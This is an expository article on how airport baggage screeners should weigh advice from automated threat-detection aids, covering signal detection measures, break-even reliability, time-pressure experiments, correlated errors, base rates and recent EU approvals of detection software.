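# When relying more on an automated aid helps and when it harms: the evidence from luggage screening

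## How screeners and automated aids judge a bag

Airport security officers called screeners look at X-ray images of passengers' cabin bags and decide whether each bag may hold a gun, a knife, a bomb or some other prohibited item. Increasingly, they work with an automated aid, a system that judges the same bag and advises the screener, who makes the final decision. An aid that is right most of the time still makes errors. A screener will repeat some of them by following its advice, but disregarding it will lead to other errors that the aid would have prevented.

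Automation researchers have long studied how often a person should follow an aid of a given quality. Luggage screening suits this question well because researchers can plant a knife in a bag and then check whether the person and the aid were right. A person's unaided accuracy is the share of decisions she gets right without the aid. Joint performance is how well the person and the aid do together, measured on the final decision.

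### One bag, four outcomes

An X-ray machine scans the bag and displays its image on the screener's monitor. Older machines produce a flat image from one or two angles, while computed tomography (CT) scanners produce a three-dimensional one. The screener searches the image and then decides, usually within seconds, whether the bag is harmless. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, treat search and decision as separate parts of the task, and a screener can fail at either. She may never look at a knife in the bag, or she may look at it and mistake it for a pen. If she judges the bag harmless, it goes back to its owner, but if she flags it, officers search it again, typically by hand and with a test for traces of explosives.

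Each decision has one of four outcomes:

| | Screener passes the bag | Screener flags the bag |
|---|---|---|
| Bag is harmless | Correct rejection | False alarm |
| Bag contains a prohibited item | Miss | Hit |

A screener's hit rate is the share of bags with a prohibited item that she flags, and her false alarm rate is the share of harmless bags that she flags. An aid's hit rate and false alarm rate are calculated the same way from its alarms. A false alarm delays a passenger by a few minutes, whereas a miss may let a weapon onto an aircraft.

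Airports cannot count the weapons their screeners miss, because a missed weapon leaves no record, and real threats are rare. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener flags it. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found that screeners at one European airport flagged an average of 88% of these projected threats; earlier studies they cite reported about 80% and 90%. They also asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images. By those ratings, about a third of projected threats look unrealistic, for example because the weapon seems to pass through another object or lies where no attacker would put it. Unrealistic images are presumably easier to catch, so 88% may overstate how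 often the same screeners find real weapons.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A hit rate alone cannot show how good a screener is. Someone who flagged every bag would have a hit rate of 100%, but also a false alarm rate of 100%. Signal detection theory, the standard framework for such tasks, therefore uses separate measures for how well a screener distinguishes bags with a threat from bags without one and how readily they raise an alarm.

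The theory assumes that every bag leaves the screener with some amount of evidence that a prohibited item is present. Bags with an item produce more evidence on average than harmless ones, but the two distributions overlap, so no cut-off sorts them perfectly. The criterion is the cut-off that she adopts: how much evidence she requires before saying that an item is present. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, in units of their standard deviation. Researchers calculate it from the hit rate H and the false alarm rate FA:

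d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. A proportion of 50% gives 0, higher proportions give positive values, and lower ones give negative values.

Suppose a screener flags 80 of 100 bags that contain a prohibited item and 50 of 1,000 harmless bags. Her hit rate is 80% and her false alarm rate is 5%, so d′ = 0.842 − (−1.645), or about 2.49. A d′ of zero would mean that she flagged dangerous and harmless bags at the same rate. Now suppose her supervisor tells her to be more careful, and she starts flagging 15% of harmless bags. If only her criterion has changed, the formula implies that her hit rate rises to about 93% while d′ stays at 2.49. She finds more prohibited items and flags three times as many harmless bags, but she is no better at telling the two kinds of bag apart.

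For baggage images this tidy picture is somewhat wrong. The formula assumes that the evidence varies equally for both sorts of bag, but prohibited items differ a good deal in how hard they are to see, which probably spreads out the evidence from bags that contain one. Sterchi and colleagues tested the point with 31 professional screeners, who judged images under two instructions: to decide as usual, or to flag bags more readily. Under the instruction to flag more readily, d′ fell. An alternative measure called d<sub>a</sub>, which allows for the unequal spread, stayed constant:

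d<sub>a</sub> = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(FA)]

The number s is the spread of the evidence from harmless bags divided by the spread from bags with an item. A value of 0.6 fitted the experiment with instructions, and a further experiment with 124 officers, who also rated their confidence, gave about 0.5. With s at 0.5, the screener who moves from 5% to 15% false alarms would raise her hit rate only to about 87%, and her d′ would drop from 2.49 to 2.18. Anyone looking only at d′ would conclude that she had become worse at the task. An aid can also make people more willing to flag bags, so a small fall in d′ among its users is weak evidence that it harmed their judgement. When researchers lack the data to estimate s directly, Sterchi and colleagues recommend always calculating d<sub>a</sub>, with s at 0.5, alongside d′.

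### Two meanings of overreliance

An aid's reliability is the share of its judgements that are correct, counting alarms and all-clears together. It is a coarse figure. Take 200 bags, half of them with a prohibited item. An aid that misses 20 items and never raises a false alarm has a reliability of 90%, and so does an aid that finds every item and wrongly flags 20 harmless bags. A screener who always followed the aid would let 20 weapons through in one case and order 20 needless searches in the other. (Where prohibited items are rare, as they are at airports, reliability depends almost wholly on how the aid treats harmless bags.)

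Reliance means following the aid's advice, whether it is an alarm or an all-clear. Compliance means following the aid when it raises an alarm. Some researchers use "reliance" only for following all-clears, so the word can refer to different measurements in different papers.

"Overreliance" is a more troublesome word because it has two meanings. It can mean a single error, in which a person accepts wrong advice on a bag she would have judged correctly alone. It can also mean a policy of following the aid more often than is best for joint performance, and underreliance means following it less often than that. A person can therefore overrely in the first sense while underrelying as a policy.

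A screener can make overreliance errors and still be right more often by following her aid. Suppose she is right on 80 bags out of 100 when working alone, her aid is right on 95, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers. If she always follows the aid, she will get five bags wrong. She would have judged four of those correctly alone, so they are overreliance errors. But she will also get 19 bags right that she would have got wrong alone.

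Following the aid every time is also overreliance as a policy if she could do better by sometimes overruling it. If she can recognise a group of bags on which she disagrees with the aid and is usually right, she should overrule it on those bags. If she can't, following it every time is the best she can do, even though it leads to the four errors. A screener can also make overreliance errors while following the aid too seldom. If she accepts this aid's advice on a random half of the bags and judges the rest alone, she will still accept some bad advice, but she would do better to follow the aid more often. So counting how often people accept bad advice can't establish that they follow an aid too much, unless the errors they avoid by following it are counted too.

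### What the advice looks like

Aids give advice in several forms, and the form affects what a screener can do with it. The Swiss research centre CASRA surveyed companies that sell software for finding guns, knives and similar items in baggage images. Its *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023) includes ten of them.

The simplest advice an automated aid gives is a signal for the whole bag. One company's product puts a red frame around the screen with the word "Alert", and several products can add a sound. The screener then knows that something may be in the bag, but she has to search for it herself.

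More commonly, the software draws a coloured box around the suspect object, which helps the screener search as well as decide. The box can also mislead the screener by marking a harmless object in a bag that contains a weapon (a miscue). Most products can name the category of item too, but CASRA warns that wrong labels inevitably become more frequent as the categories become finer.

A graded warning also shows the software's level of confidence that the object is a threat. Most of the products calculate a confidence score, but few show it to the screener by default. Without it, low-confidence and near-certain alarms look the same on the screen, so the screener has less information when deciding whether to overrule one.

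An aid can also clear bags without anyone seeing their images. Under this arrangement, which the industry calls "alarm-only viewing" or "image on alarm only", the screener looks only at the images that the software has flagged. She can still reject an alarm, but she cannot overrule an all-clear. The airport has in effect decided to follow every all-clear, so the checkpoint misses any threat that the software misses.

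### Detectors in airports in 2026

Airports use two kinds of automated aid to screen cabin bags. They have used the older kind, explosives detection systems, for years. These systems recognise explosives by their material, whatever their shape. The UK Department for Transport's *Advanced cabin baggage detection systems* divides them into three standards, C1 to C3. At C3, passengers can leave liquids and large electronic devices in their bags. In July, the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC, 2026) published a 32-page list of tested cabin-bag systems.

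Systems that recognise guns, knives and other objects by their shape are much newer, and the equivalent list for them is two pages long. The industry calls them automated prohibited items detection systems (APIDS). They use deep learning, in which software learns to recognise objects from many example images. The makers who gave CASRA figures in 2023 mostly reported hit rates above 80%, and often above 90%, with guns slightly easier to detect than knives. They reported false alarm rates from almost 0% to 10%. Each maker chose its own test items, so the figures can't be used to compare products, and they predate the current approvals. Training images are scarce for some items. The European Union's *AI-powered weapons detection* (2026) describes the systems as still "data constrained" because objects such as firearm parts seldom turn up in baggage.

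The legal basis for alarm-only viewing in the EU is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566*, which applied from 1 April 2023. Where an airport uses ordinary X-ray equipment, a screener must view every image. Where it uses explosives detection equipment, either a screener must view each image or APIDS software must analyse it, so screeners may view only the images that raise an alarm. A person must still resolve every alarm from the software to her own satisfaction. The regulation provides for three standards of APIDS but leaves their detailed requirements to a separate decision. Its text sets no minimum hit rate or maximum false alarm rate, so a reader cannot work out how reliable a product is from the fact that it meets Standard 1.

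ECAC's member states set up a programme in which laboratories test products against the standards. ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* states that the evaluation is not an approval or certification by ECAC, and that national authorities remain responsible for approval. A good result does make a product automatically eligible for EU approval, and companies tend to announce it as "ECAC certification".

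The APIDS list that ECAC (2026) issued on 7 January contained one system, SeeTrue's software for two related CT scanners made by Analogic and Rapiscan. The update that ECAC (2026) published on 28 July also listed a system from Smiths Detection for its own CT scanner, with a first date of 10 April. Both systems are at Standard 1. Each result applies only to the listed configuration, including the algorithm version and the tray part numbers.

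In November the American company BigBear.ai announced that its Pangiam software had met Standard 1 with a scanner from SureScan. Drawing on the company's announcement, Scott (2026), in *BigBear.ai (NYSE: BBAI) Joins Exclusive Two-Member Club*, adds that scanner manufacturers hold most of the entries on the list, which would mean it had grown in other ways since July.

National approvals began earlier. Smiths Detection's software passed Dutch tests in 2024, as Passenger Terminal Today reported, and German approval followed. The German police tested it against Standard 1 and some additional national requirements, according to Airport Technology. In January 2026 Fraport, the operator of Frankfurt Airport, announced regular use on more than 50 CT scanners, in all terminals. According to Fraport's *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security*, the software helps staff evaluate the images, and staff make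 the final decisions about the items it detects. The makers want a larger change in screeners' work. Smiths Detection promotes its product as a way for screeners to "bypass routine image review", and SeeTrue advertises image-on-alarm-only operation. The Smiths announcement names no airport that already works this way.

Most experiments on how people follow such advice have used none of these products. The researchers simulated an aid, deciding beforehand on which images it would be right. This let them vary its reliability while holding everything else constant, which no airport could do. But the simulation does not reproduce how commercial detectors fail, which depends on features of the image such as a blade seen edge-on, a pile of overlapping objects, or a metal bag support that resembles a knife. Awkward angles and overlapping objects also make threats harder for people to find, so a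 real aid and a real screener may fail on the same bags more often than the example of the 100 bags assumed. There is still little direct evidence on the new detectors. CASRA has run an eye-tracking experiment on how they change the way screeners search an image, but has not yet reported the results.

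## When following the aid more often raises accuracy

Suppose a screener is right on a share H of bags when she works alone, and her aid is right on a share R. She follows the aid on some bags and judges the rest herself. She picks those bags at random, because she cannot tell when its advice is good. If p is the share of bags on which she follows it, then

accuracy = pR + (1 − p)H = H + p(R − H)

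If R is larger than H, her accuracy rises with p, and she does best by following the aid every time. If R is smaller than H, she does best by ignoring it. At R = H, the break-even point, her accuracy is the same however often she follows it.

Here are the results for a screener who is right on 80% of bags alone:

| Share of bags on which she follows the aid | Aid right on 95% of bags | Aid right on 60% of bags |
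|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 70% |
| 90% | 93.5% | 62% |
| All | 95% | 60% |

Raising the rate at which the screener follows the aid from 50% to 90% increases her accuracy by six percentage points with the good aid and lowers it by eight with the poor one. With an aid that was right on 82% of bags, the same change would increase her accuracy by less than one point. Meyer and Kuchar (2020) use a different method in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* and reach a similar conclusion, that giving an aid the wrong weight does the most harm when the person and the aid differ widely in ability.

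Estimates of p depend on how researchers measure it. Following the aid changes nothing when the screener already agrees with it, so Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, count only the disagreements. Counting how often the final decision matches the advice is cruder and gives much higher figures, because it includes the agreements. Our screener and the good aid will agree on 77 bags out of 100 if their errors are unrelated. If the screener then follows the aid on half of the other 23, the final decision will match the advice on about 88 bags.

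The equation also assumes that considering advice doesn't reduce the user's own accuracy. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, drop that assumption. In their example, a decision maker is right 60% of the time alone and has an aid that is right 70% of the time. Weighing the advice takes time, so when he rejects it and solves the problem himself, he is right only 40% of the time. If he accepts half the advice, he is right 55% of the time, less often than without the aid. In this example, the aid improves his accuracy only if he accepts more than two-thirds of its advice.

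Wickens and Dixon (2007) informally reviewed experimental results and put the break-even point at 70% reliability. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, pooled 34 comparisons from 12 studies and estimated it at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. Only two of the studies, both by the same research group, found that an aid made people do worse, and without them there would have been no break-even point to estimate. I also doubt that one figure could apply to every task, since an aid with 70% reliability should help a person who is right 60% of the time and harm one who is right 80% of the time.

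### Errors made and errors prevented

Here is the earlier count for a screener who always follows the good aid, with the poor aid added. It again covers 100 bags and assumes that her errors are unrelated to the aid's:

| | Aid right on 95 bags | Aid right on 60 bags |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 76 | 48 |
| Only the aid right (error prevented) | 19 | 12 |
| Only the screener right (overreliance error) | 4 | 32 |
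| Both wrong | 1 | 8 |

The good aid brings a net gain of 15 bags. The poor aid prevents 12 errors but causes 32, a net loss of 20. These net figures are again the differences between R and H.

She would do better still, getting 99 bags right, if she followed the good aid on the 19 bags where only it was right and overruled it on the four where only she was. Many researchers treat this as the goal. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), for example, defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. But when she and the aid disagree in a yes-or-no task, one of them must be right. To know which, she would have to know whether the bag holds a weapon, and then she wouldn't need the aid. So 99% is an upper limit that no realistic screener will reach.

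To beat the aid's 95%, she needs only to be right more often than wrong when she overrules it. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) calls this "human correction". This is hard with a good aid, because the aid is right in 19 of the 23 disagreements. Say she catches three of its four errors but also overrules it on four of the 19 bags where it was right. She is then right on 94 bags, one fewer than if she had never overruled it. With the poor aid, if she were equally good at telling good advice from bad, she would be right on between 81 and 82 bags, slightly more than she manages alone.

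The method of Guo and colleagues separates two causes of her lost accuracy. She followed the good aid in 16 of the 23 disagreements, but the ideal number was 19. If she had chosen those 16 perfectly, she would have been right on 96 bags. So of the five bags between her score and the best possible score, she lost three by following the aid too seldom and two by following it on the wrong bags. These problems may need different remedies. Telling her how accurate the aid is might fix the first. Fixing the second requires her to know where the aid fails, and Lehner and colleagues suggest teaching users roughly how an aid works or having it flag cases where its advice is doubtful.

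### Two effects of time pressure

A screener in a hurry has less time to search the image, so she may follow the aid more often, which raises p in the equation. She will probably also be less accurate on the bags she judges herself, which lowers H.

Suppose that hurrying makes a screener follow the aid on 90% of bags instead of 50%, and lowers her accuracy on the other bags from 80% to 70%. If the aid is 95% accurate, her overall accuracy rises from 87.5% to 92.5%. If the aid is 60% accurate, it falls from 70% to 61%. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) reports this pattern of benefit and harm in a simulated drone task.

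The benefit with the good aid comes entirely from the extra reliance. If she had followed it on 90% of bags without hurrying, she would have reached 93.5%. The overall change is

change in accuracy = (p₂ − p₁)(R − H₁) − (1 − p₂)(H₁ − H₂)

where 1 marks the values without time pressure and 2 the values with it. The first term is the effect of following the aid more often, and the second is the loss on the bags that she still judges herself. With the good aid, these come to a gain of six points and a loss of one.

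If her reliance rose less, her accuracy with the good aid could fall. She would have to follow it on 70% of bags, up from 50%, just to offset the drop in her own accuracy. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), time pressure raised the average weight that pathologists gave to AI advice only from 0.48 to 0.54. This weight measures how far someone moves towards the advice, so it is a rough stand-in for p. If p rose by that amount while H fell from 80% to 70%, accuracy with the good aid would drop from about 87% to 83.5%.

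Hurrying also moves the break-even point. An aid that is right on 75% of bags is less accurate than our screener when she has time but more accurate than she is when she hurries, so she should follow it more often under time pressure. Even so, her accuracy falls from 77.5% when she has time and follows the aid on half the bags to 74.5% when she hurries and follows it on 90%.

More time doesn't necessarily make people more selective, either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), longer deliberation was associated with rejecting more of an AI's advice, both wrong and correct. That looks more like a lower p than a better ability to spot errors.

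### When both fail on the same bags

The figure of 99% depended on the screener and the aid making unrelated errors, which is unlikely where cluttered bags are hard for both. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the formula

P(both wrong) = e<sub>H</sub>e<sub>A</sub> + ρ√(e<sub>H</sub>(1 − e<sub>H</sub>)e<sub>A</sub>(1 − e<sub>A</sub>))

where e<sub>H</sub> and e<sub>A</sub> are the error rates of the human and the aid, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 20% and 5% and a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on 3.6 bags out of 100, up from one. The ceiling for selective use falls from 99% to 96.4%.

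The break-even rule still holds when the screener and the aid tend to err on the same bags. Always following the good aid now prevents 16.4 errors and adds 1.4 overreliance errors, so the net gain is still 15 bags. This overlap weakens the case for overruling the aid, because the screener can correct fewer of its errors.

Correlations of about this size occur in other tasks. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested people and AI models on detecting synthetic images and found a correlation between the two of 0.26 to 0.34, depending on the model. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.41 on a set of judgements about AI safety. In that study, panels of three people were right on 62.5% of items and the AI on 65.3%. Always choosing whichever was right would have given 78% to 79% accuracy, compared with about 87% if their errors had been unrelated.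 Neither study used baggage images.

An example from Lehner and colleagues shows how much overlap can matter. Their user accepts 70% of correct advice and 30% of wrong advice, from an aid that is right 70% of the time. Suppose he is right 60% of the time when he works the problem out himself. If his errors are unrelated to the aid's, he reaches 74% and beats it. If he is only ever right where the aid is right too, he reaches 67% and would do better to accept everything. (They call the effect of overlap small, but the figure they compare with the 67% is for a less accurate user.)

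People may not allow for the overlap between an aid's predictions and their own information. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists neglected this overlap and also gave AI predictions too little weight. A person who neglects the overlap will treat the aid's agreement as stronger confirmation than it is.

### Costly misses and rare weapons

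Accuracy counts a missed weapon and a needless search as one error each, but an airport would not weigh them equally. Suppose a screener checks 100 bags, half of them with a weapon, and misses ten weapons and wrongly flags ten harmless bags. A cautious aid misses one weapon and wrongly flags 24 bags. It is right on only 75% of bags against her 80%, so by the break-even rule she should ignore it. But if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, her errors are equivalent to 110 false alarms and the aid's to 34. An aid that missed 15 weapons and never raised a false alarm would be right on 85% of bags, but its errors would be equivalent to 150 false alarms.

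The same rule applies to the average harm from errors: following the aid more often helps when its errors do less harm on average than the screener's. She can also treat the aid's alarms and all-clears differently. For example, she might accept nearly all of the cautious aid's all-clears but check its alarms herself.

How far she should trust an alarm depends on how common weapons are. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, derive it from Bayes' theorem:

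positive predictive value = (hit rate × π) / (hit rate × π + false alarm rate × (1 − π))

Consider an aid with a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%. If half of 1,000 bags contain a prohibited item, the aid raises 475 correct alarms and 25 false ones, so its positive predictive value (the share of its alarms that are correct) is 95%. If only one bag in 1,000 contains an item, then among 100,000 bags it raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. Its positive predictive value falls to about 2%, although its reliability (the share of all bags it classifies correctly) is still 95%. Only about one in 19,000 of its all-clears is wrong.

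When only one bag in 1,000 contains a weapon, reliability is nearly useless for deciding whether to follow the aid or the screener's own judgment. An aid that never raised an alarm would be right on 99.9% of bags. Under the simple rule of following whichever is more reliable, every screener should follow that aid, and they would then miss every weapon.

Laboratory studies usually make targets much more common than they are at airports. Rein and colleagues list a baggage experiment whose aid had a hit rate of 90%, a false alarm rate of 25% and a positive predictive value of 47%, which implies a weapon in about one bag in five. Sterchi and colleagues cite experiments in which participants flagged a smaller share of bags, both with and without targets, when targets became rarer, so a person's hit rate in the laboratory may not match their hit rate at an airport.

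Costs and rarity together determine how much evidence a screener should require. In the analysis by Meyer and Kuchar, she should flag a bag when its image is at least β* times as likely to come from a bag with an item as from a harmless one:

β* = (chance of harmless, given the advice / chance of an item, given the advice) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If one bag in 1,000 contains a prohibited item, the odds after an alarm from the aid above are about 53 to 1 that the bag is harmless. Whether the screener should reject most alarms depends on how bad a miss is compared with confirming a false alarm. If the two errors are equally bad, β* is 53, and she should reject most alarms. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, β* is about 0.05, and she should confirm an alarm unless the image strongly suggests that the bag is harmless.

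### Benchmarks for joint performance

Researchers need a benchmark to judge how well people use an aid. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, describe several strategies and predict joint performance under each one from the abilities of the person and the aid.

Under the coin-flip strategy, the person settles every disagreement at random. In the equation, p is then 50%, so joint accuracy is the average of her accuracy and the aid's. Under probability matching, she follows the aid as often as it is right, so she sides with a 95% accurate aid in 95% of disagreements. When she can't tell which advice is wrong, she would be right more often by always siding with that aid. Under the strategy of letting the better party decide, she always follows an aid that is more accurate than she is and always ignores one that is less accurate.

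Someone who uses yes-or-no advice as well as possible requires less evidence to flag a bag after an alarm and more after an all-clear. Meyer and Kuchar work through a case in which the person and the aid each have a d′ of 1, half the cases are targets, and a false alarm is half as bad as a miss. On a scale where zero is midway between the average evidence for targets and for non-targets, her best criterion is −0.69 without the aid, −1.32 after an alarm, and 0.31 after an all-clear. She overrules the aid only when her own evidence is strong enough to outweigh its advice.

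Optimal weighting requires an aid that reports how strong its evidence is. The person averages its evidence with her own, giving more weight to whichever source is more sensitive. For independent judgements, joint sensitivity is then

d′<sub>joint</sub> = √(d′<sub>person</sub>² + d′<sub>aid</sub>²)

If the screener and the aid each have a d′ of 1, this gives a combined d′ of 1.41. If the aid reports only "yes" or "no", the best possible combined d′ is about 1.3, because the screener can't tell how strong the aid's evidence is.

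The table applies these strategies to the screener who is right on 80% of bags. It assumes that half the bags contain an item, that misses and false alarms are equally common and equally serious, and that her errors are unrelated to the aid's. The figures for yes-or-no advice use the formulas in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*.

| Strategy | Joint accuracy, 95% aid | Joint accuracy, 60% aid |
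|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 87.5% | 70% |
| Probability matching | 94.3% | 68% |
| Better party decides | 95% | 80% |
| Best use of yes-or-no advice | 95.5% | 80.7% |
| Optimal weighting | 96.8% | 81% |

Most of the possible gain or loss in accuracy depends on knowing whether the aid or the screener is better. With the good aid, a screener who uses its yes-or-no advice perfectly is only half a point more accurate than one who follows it blindly. She overrules it on between one and two bags in 100, and is right about two-thirds of the time when she does. With the poor aid, she is less than one point more accurate than she would be working alone.

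Bartlett and McCarley point out that to weight the two sources optimally, a person would have to know how her own evidence and the aid's evidence each vary with and without a target, and how the two compare in sensitivity, and then compute a weighted average on every trial. She could do well without exact weights, reaching about 96% with the good aid by weighting both sources equally. The participants in their experiments, who judged the dominant colour of dot patterns with a 93% reliable aid, came closest to probability matching. Those in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022) came closest to the coin flip.

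## The view that people rely too little on accurate aids

A screener who chooses roughly at random whenever she disagrees with a 95% accurate aid ends up 7.5 percentage points less accurate than the aid. Stephen Rice, a psychologist then at New Mexico State University, and his colleagues studied this kind of loss in the late 2000s. They argued that people second-guess a highly reliable aid when they have time to, and that their second guesses are worse than its advice, so their remedy was to give people less time to decide.

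The earliest paper in this line is *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008), a four-page paper that Rice and three colleagues wrote for a human factors conference in New York. Little about its experiment is certain. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, cite it as one of four works in which extreme time pressure made people follow an aid more, but they don't give its task, reliability levels, number of participants or numerical results. It is unconfirmed whether the experiment used luggage images, so it can't count as evidence about luggage screening. Rice published other papers on automation that year, so a figure cited elsewhere as "Rice 2008" may come from a different experiment. The title mentions only gains, and the evidence that hurrying does harm when the aid is poor comes from a study published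 the following year.

### Hurrying people with a good aid and a poor one

Rice and colleagues presented that study at an aviation psychology symposium in 2009. Participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task, with advice from an automated aid. The researchers independently varied the aid's reliability and the time available, so some people hurried with a reliable aid and others with an unreliable one. People under time pressure followed the aid more than people who had longer to evaluate its advice. The joint performance of person and aid improved when the aid was highly reliable and suffered when it was not.

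The improvement with the reliable aid is more informative than the drop with the unreliable one. With the reliable aid, the extra reliance presumably more than made up for any loss in people's own accuracy. With the unreliable aid, the extra reliance and a loss in people's own accuracy could both have lowered performance, so the drop doesn't establish how much harm the extra reliance did. Suppose a screener follows a 60% accurate aid on half her bags and uses her own judgment on the rest. If hurrying lowers her own accuracy from 80% to 70%, her joint accuracy falls from 70% to 65% even if she follows the aid no more than before.

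Rice and colleagues saw the results as offering "a potential technique for eradicating the problem of under-dependence" on highly reliable systems. The technique is suitable only for such systems, because hurrying people does not teach them which advice to accept. An airport would need to establish how accurate its aid was on its own bags before using the technique.

### Doing worse than the aid alone

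The central finding comes from *Automation reliance under time pressure* (Rice and Keller, 2009), which Tunstall and Rice summarise in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013). People with enough time and a highly reliable aid tended to ignore its recommendations and did worse than the aid would have done alone. People under time pressure tended to comply and did as well as the aid or better.

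People who always follow the aid can only match its accuracy, so the hurried participants who did better than the aid either caught some of its errors or had a lucky run of trials. Overruling the aid correctly once in 100 trials, and never incorrectly, would have been enough to beat it.

The best evidence that people rely too little on accurate aids is that people who were not rushed were less accurate with the aid than the aid was alone. Their interventions therefore reduced accuracy on balance, however researchers measure reliance.

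Other researchers have found the same shortfall. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, review experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with advice from facial recognition software. In one, people using the software did significantly worse than the software alone. Most of them failed to catch its errors, and they also overturned correct decisions. In another, the software was always right, and people who saw its decisions still did not reach 100%. The second experiment is a particularly clean test because every departure from a perfect aid's advice is a mistake. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, found that people judging luggage images also mostly did worse than the aid alone, although hurrying them did not help.

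### Whether the habit outlasts the hurry

Hurrying screeners all the time would make them less accurate whenever they judged a bag for themselves. It would be better to hurry them only during training. If they kept following the aid once they had more time, they would benefit from relying on it more without their own judgement getting worse.

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2010), in *Retention of a Time Pressure Heuristic in a Target Identification Task*, tested whether people would keep the habit of complying with an aid after time pressure ended. Seventy-two students at New Mexico State University searched for targets over two sessions with an aid that was 95% reliable. Some worked under time pressure in both sessions, some in neither, some only in the first and some only in the second. Students who began under time pressure did just as well in the second session whether or not the pressure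 continued. According to Rice and colleagues, these students had learned that complying with the aid worked well, and they kept complying when they had time to overrule it.

In the previous section's example, a screener who keeps following a good aid gains one point when she stops hurrying. An experiment with 72 people could easily miss a difference that small, and could also miss a much larger one. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 18 students, and comparing two groups of 18 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is nearly a full standard deviation. A finding of "just as well" is therefore compatible with some loss of the benefit.

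For training, the most important comparison is between students who had time pressure only in the first session and students who never had it. Both groups practised with an accurate aid in that session, and practice alone may make people more willing to follow it. In one of the face-matching studies that Hua and colleagues review, almost half the participants who had not trusted the software beforehand said afterwards that it had helped them, although nobody had hurried them. Rice and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, between two groups that both began under pressure. It shows that the benefit lasted into a second session, but not how much of it came from the time pressure. Two sessions are also too few to tell whether the habit would last through months of shifts.

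### Consistency and trust

One possible explanation is that hurried people come to trust the aid more. Rice and Trafimow (2012) offered a different one in *Time pressure heuristics can improve performance due to increased consistency*, which is that the heuristics people use under time pressure can improve their performance by making them more consistent.

A change in trust is a change in what a person believes about the aid, but she can apply the same rule more consistently without changing her beliefs. A screener might always believe that her aid is right on about nine bags in ten. With plenty of time, she follows it on some bags and overrules it on others, depending on which doubts occur to her, but in a hurry she has less time for doubts and does the same thing with every bag.

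The paper draws on potential performance theory, a method for separating the errors people make because their strategy is bad from the errors they make because they apply it erratically. (The group also applied it to hurried work in *Using PPT to correct for inconsistency in a speeded task* (2010).) People judge the same cases twice, and the researcher checks how often their two answers agree. A formula borrowed from the theory of psychological testing then estimates how well they would do if they were perfectly consistent:

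r<sub>potential</sub> = r<sub>observed</sub> / √r<sub>consistency</sub>

Here r<sub>observed</sub> is the correlation between a person's answers and the correct ones, and r<sub>consistency</sub> is the correlation between her first and second sets of answers.

The screener who is right on 80% of bags alone and follows a 95% accurate aid on a random half of them is right on 87.5% of bags overall. If half the bags contain a prohibited item, and misses and false alarms are equally common, that is a correlation of 0.75 with the truth. If she judges the same bags twice and her own opinion of each bag never changes, her answer will differ the second time on about half of the 23% of bags where she and the aid disagree. Her two sets of answers therefore match on 88.5% of bags, a correlation of 0.77. The formula gives a potential correlation of about 0.85, or an accuracy of 92.7%. By this measure,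 inconsistency lowers her accuracy by about five percentage points.

But consistency alone doesn't make anyone accurate. If this screener ignored the aid on every bag, she would be perfectly consistent but right on only 80% of them. If she always followed an aid that was 60% accurate, she would be just as consistent and even less accurate. Consistency also doesn't explain why hurried people settle on the aid's answer rather than their own. The most likely reason is that reading the advice takes a moment, while searching the image takes several seconds. Rieger and colleagues similarly note that the earlier studies used much stronger time pressure than their own, which may have forced people to depend on the aid.

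*Time-pressure effects on performance in a base-rate task* (2004) reports a parallel result from a task with no aid. People learned from experience to predict which outcome would follow a cue. In one comparison, time pressure made them predict the more likely outcome more often, and their performance improved. If one of two outcomes occurs on 75% of trials, someone who predicts it on a random 75% of trials will be right 62.5% of the time, whereas someone who always predicts it will be right 75% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a person who sides with an accurate aid only some of the time. Because there was no aid, trust in one can't explain the improvement. But the improvement appeared in only one comparison, so it is modest support for the idea that hurrying makes people more consistent in general.

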